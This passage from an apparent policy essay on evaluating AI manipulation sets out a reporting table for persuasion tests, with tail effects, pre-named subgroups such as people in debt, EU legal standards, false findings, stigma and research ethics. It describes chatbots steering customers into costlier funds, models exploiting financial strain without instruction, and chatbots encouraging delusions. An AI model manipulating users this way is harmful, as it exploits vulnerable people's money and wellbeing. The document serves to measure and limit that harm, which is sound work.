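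**The share past the harm threshold** is very uncertain, and the table should show that. Among a million customers, 0.06% is about 600 people and 8.6% is 86,000. The higher figure is an upper limit from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any shape of distribution. It does assume that the spread is exactly 8 points, and with a spread of 9 the limit would be nearly 11%. A developer who published only the lower figure would be relying on an assumption about the distribution's shape that fails in the cases that matter most.

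The report should also justify its threshold. Suppose the expensive fund charges 1.5 percentage points more a year than the cheap one. For a customer with £50,000 in savings, a 30-point shift moves £15,000 into the expensive fund and costs £225 a year. A reader who thinks this loss is too small to count as harm, or that a smaller one would already be serious, can then ask for the share at another threshold. Yu and colleagues recommend basing levels of severity on existing research or regulation, as trauma medicine does with its injury scale.

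**The tail mean** is a lower limit, apart from sampling error, because it relies on predictions from people's traits. With a spread of 8 points, the true figure can't be more than 28. Together, the two lines give a range of about 15 to 28 points.

**The groups named in advance** show who some of these people are. The developer chose debt and age because both plausibly affect how people respond to financial advice. Reporting the result for over-65s matters even though it was close to everyone else's, because if developers reported only the groups that stood out, readers couldn't tell how many others they had checked.

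**The exclusions** show who the results don't cover. Suppose the excluded 8% of adults would have moved by 30 points on average. The average effect among all adults would then be 0.92 × 4 + 0.08 × 30, or about 6.1 points, which is above the developer's limit. The test provides no evidence against this, so the developer can't assume the 4-point average holds for all customers.

**The smallest detectable difference** helps readers interpret the result for a group that didn't clearly differ from the others. Both figures in the table are differences that the evaluation had an 80% chance of detecting. It would probably have detected a 10-point difference for a group making up 5% of participants, but could easily have missed one that size for a group making up 1%.

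The table covers only people who had the conversation, so the developer should also estimate what share of customers have it. If half of the app's customers ask about funds each month, the model can affect ten times as many people as it would if 5% did. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation for benchmarks and find that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they imply for real use. They also recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency rather than a probability of harm, since it depends on the prompts the researchers chose.

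### A decision the extra lines change, and one they don't

The average effect is within its limit, but the effect on people in debt is not. The interval for that group runs from 10 to 16 points, and the limit is 10. The developer therefore can't release the assistant as planned, but it could forbid companies from giving the model a sales goal, or require the app to show every customer a neutral comparison of fees before any money moves. Neither measure requires identifying who is in debt.

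The developer then only has to retest the group that failed. If the fee comparison reduces the effect on people in debt to 5 points, a retest with about 500 of them has an 80% chance of passing. This is much cheaper than repeating the whole test. Without the report's separate result for that group, the developer wouldn't have known whom to recruit.

Suppose a second model has an average effect of 12 points, with an interval from 11 to 13. It fails the first limit, so the average alone is enough for the developer to decide against release. The other lines may still help the developer fix the model. For example, if the effect is about 12 points in every group, a safeguard for people in debt won't solve the problem.

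The extra lines also change nothing if a model's average is low, its spread is between 0 and 4 points, and every group is close to the average. They are still reassuring, because the developer can say that it looked for concentrated effects and report how large an effect it could have missed.

These decisions depend on the developer having set a limit for groups. Without one, the developer could publish a worrying result and release the model anyway. Google's published threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, which a 13-point shift among people in debt would probably not reach, at least in a single savings app. Google could publish the whole table and still find the model acceptable under its framework, though its other policies might lead to a different decision. Fuller reporting would change more decisions if developers also committed to acting on the results.

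### What European law requires

Some legal standards already account for people who differ from the average. The table compares two EU laws and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Whose response matters | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general test | The average consumer, or the average member of a group that the trader targets | Practices likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made |
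| The same directive, vulnerable consumers | The average member of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group | The same, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on the group |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | A person or group vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
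| Code of Practice, harmful manipulation | Mainly large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour |

The directive defines influence much as an experiment does, by comparing a consumer's decision with the one they would otherwise have made. For people who are particularly vulnerable to a practice because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, it uses the average over their group instead of the average over everyone. The lines for groups named in advance are therefore the most relevant part of the reporting table, and the spread would matter less. According to the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not a statistical test, so a court would treat an experiment as evidence but still use its own judgement.

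Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, the three listed characteristics are only examples, and vulnerability can also depend on the situation. An authority can even assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person it was aimed at. A chatbot that adapts to each customer could well count as highly personalised. The authority would then need to know the user-level effect, which an experiment can rarely estimate precisely for one person, so it would have to rely on the conversation itself and evidence about similar people.

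The directive may discourage testing because it requires that the trader be able to foresee the effect on a vulnerable group. A developer that has never tested for effects on people in debt can argue that it had no reason to expect a problem, but a developer that has published the table above cannot. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating a reasonable test of foreseeable groups as part of the care they expect from any trader.

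The AI Act protects individuals as well as groups, so a system can break the rule even if the average member of a group is unaffected. Its list of vulnerabilities is narrower in some ways than the directive's. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a specific social or economic situation can include a temporary one, such as being over-indebted, but not loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. A chatbot that exploits loneliness could still fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which covers everyone.

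People in problem debt may well count as vulnerable under the Act, and the savings assistant clearly affects them more than it affects other people. But the developer would have to judge whether losing £225 a year is significant harm, and the answer may differ for someone already behind on rent. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so no such test can show directly that a system meets the Act's threshold. A report can show how much the system influences people in a low-stakes setting, and the developer then has to argue what harm the same influence would cause in real life.

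The Code of Practice defines harmful manipulation mostly in terms of scale. The definition covers attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially in long conversations where people can't easily detect the influence. It also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics. A developer could reasonably read this as a reason to test groups separately, but the code doesn't prescribe particular statistics.

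The more general requirements may matter more. A template safety framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity is whether a result holds outside the experiment. A test that excludes people with mental health conditions has little external validity for a companion app, and readers can easily see this from the report's line on exclusions.

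A later version of the template by METR (2025) quotes the code's commitment to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which must go beyond best practice. If a few developers began reporting the spread of effects and the effects on groups, other signatories would find it harder to justify reporting only an average.

### False findings, misuse and stigma

Critics of subgroup analysis rightly worry about false findings. Suppose an analyst tests 20 traits at the 5% significance level. Only one trait matters, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, the analyst gets 0.95 false findings and 0.8 true ones, so more than half of the findings are false. If the analyst repeats the test for each finding on new participants, the averages fall to about 0.05 false findings and 0.64 true ones, so about 7% of the remaining findings are false.

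The table deals with this problem by giving different kinds of evidence different roles. Only results for groups named in advance can block a release. If an algorithm finds another group, the developer should report the finding as a lead and test it on new people. A real problem may go unaddressed during that time, so a safeguard that is easy to add and helps everyone, such as the fee comparison, may be worth adding before the second test.

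A more difficult objection is that manipulators could also use a report on who is easy to manipulate. A fraudster could read the table above and buy a list of people in debt to target.

The risk that a report helps fraudsters choose victims depends on what the developer publishes. Fraudsters would learn little from reading that people short of money are worth targeting. Some of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested exploited financial strain without being told to. Publishing an algorithm that predicts effects from 30 traits would be more dangerous, because anyone who had it could rank millions of potential victims. The developer can publish the tail mean without releasing the algorithm, its trait weights or the messages that worked best on each group.

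Regulators and outside auditors may need these details to check the result. Developers already plan for confidential sharing in some cases. Under its framework, Google aims to share relevant information, possibly including evaluation results, with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Developers could share the details of manipulation tests in a similar way, without waiting for a risk that serious.

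Participants in the test also need protection. Eight conversations per person produce a small persuasion profile, a record of which arguments worked on that person. The developer needs these records to estimate how much susceptibility varies between people, but doesn't need names. It can store identities separately, delete the link between identities and records after the last session, and avoid publishing results for groups so small that someone could recognise a member.

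Finally, the results could stigmatise people. Biometrics researchers called people "goats" and "worms", but a label such as "gullible" would do more damage because it sounds like a judgement of someone's intelligence. It would also often be wrong, since only about a quarter of the returning participants whose estimates were in the highest 5% in the invented test would truly be in the top 5%.

Labelling the whole group would not be much better. Suppose effects are normally distributed with the same spread among people in debt and among everyone else. About 45% of people in debt would then move by less than 12 points, and nearly two-thirds of the customers who move by more than 12 points would not be in debt. A safeguard that covered only people in debt would miss most of the strongly affected customers and single out many people who didn't need it.

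Developers can reduce the stigma by describing what a model did rather than what people are like. "This model moved people in debt by 13 points when it promoted a fund" is a finding about one system and one task. "People in debt are easily manipulated" is a much broader claim, and there is little evidence that susceptibility carries over between models and tasks. The first wording also makes it clearer that the problem is the developer's to fix.

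### Ethics and cost

The people at greatest risk from manipulation are also those researchers have most reason to exclude from experiments on it. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions for this reason. But if every developer does the same, nobody will know how models affect these people, who will use the models anyway. Researchers therefore face a conflict between limiting harm and selecting participants fairly, both of which are required by the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics that Akbulut and colleagues cite.

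One way to protect vulnerable participants is to make the experiment nearly harmless. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and put only a few pounds at stake. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, then had to complete a quiz to show they had understood. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the study. With precautions like these, it seems reasonable to recruit people who are in debt or over 65. A researcher could start with a few participants, check on them a week later and continue only if nobody is worse off.

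This approach may be too risky for some kinds of manipulation. An invented fund won't upset many people, but a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions might do lasting harm that debriefing couldn't reliably undo, even in a short study. In such cases, an evaluator can test the model's behaviour with simulated users and measure people's responses in a safer way.

One such way is to randomise protection instead of manipulation. Suppose a developer has a new safeguard that makes its chatbot less likely to agree with delusional ideas, but must introduce it gradually for technical reasons. It could choose at random which users get the safeguard first, then compare the two groups' later well-being. Nobody would receive a worse chatbot than they already had. The comparison would show how much harm the safeguard prevents, including among people whom no ethics committee would allow into a manipulation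 experiment, but not how much harm remains. Delaying the safeguard for some users would be hard to defend if the developer already knew that it worked and could give it to everyone at once.

If a group cannot be tested ethically, its line in the report should read "not tested". Readers could take a blank or missing line to mean that there is nothing to worry about.

The extra conversations would cost little for a company that trains frontier models, even with recruitment, software and staff included. In the invented test, if each conversation takes 14 minutes, eight extra conversations for each of 1,000 people take about 1,900 hours. At £12 an hour, payments to participants alone would be roughly £22,000, compared with about £17,000 for the 6,000 single conversations.

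Repeated trials cost much more when the aim is to identify individuals. But no line in the table requires a reliable estimate for any individual, and there are good reasons not to produce one.

Detecting small differences in small groups is also expensive, and can take nearly as many participants as UK AISI needed to test 19 models. Most developers won't run tests this large for every release, but they can look for larger differences or recruit extra people from the groups they are most concerned about.

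Developers also don't need to complete the whole table for every update. Google carries out a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and may use lighter tests to decide whether a later version needs another full assessment. A developer could do the same with manipulation by completing the whole table for a new model, then retesting each update only on the average and the groups that came closest to their limits. The shorter test would miss an update that affected a different group, so the developer should complete the whole table again whenever it changes how the model learns from user feedback or what the model knows about its users.
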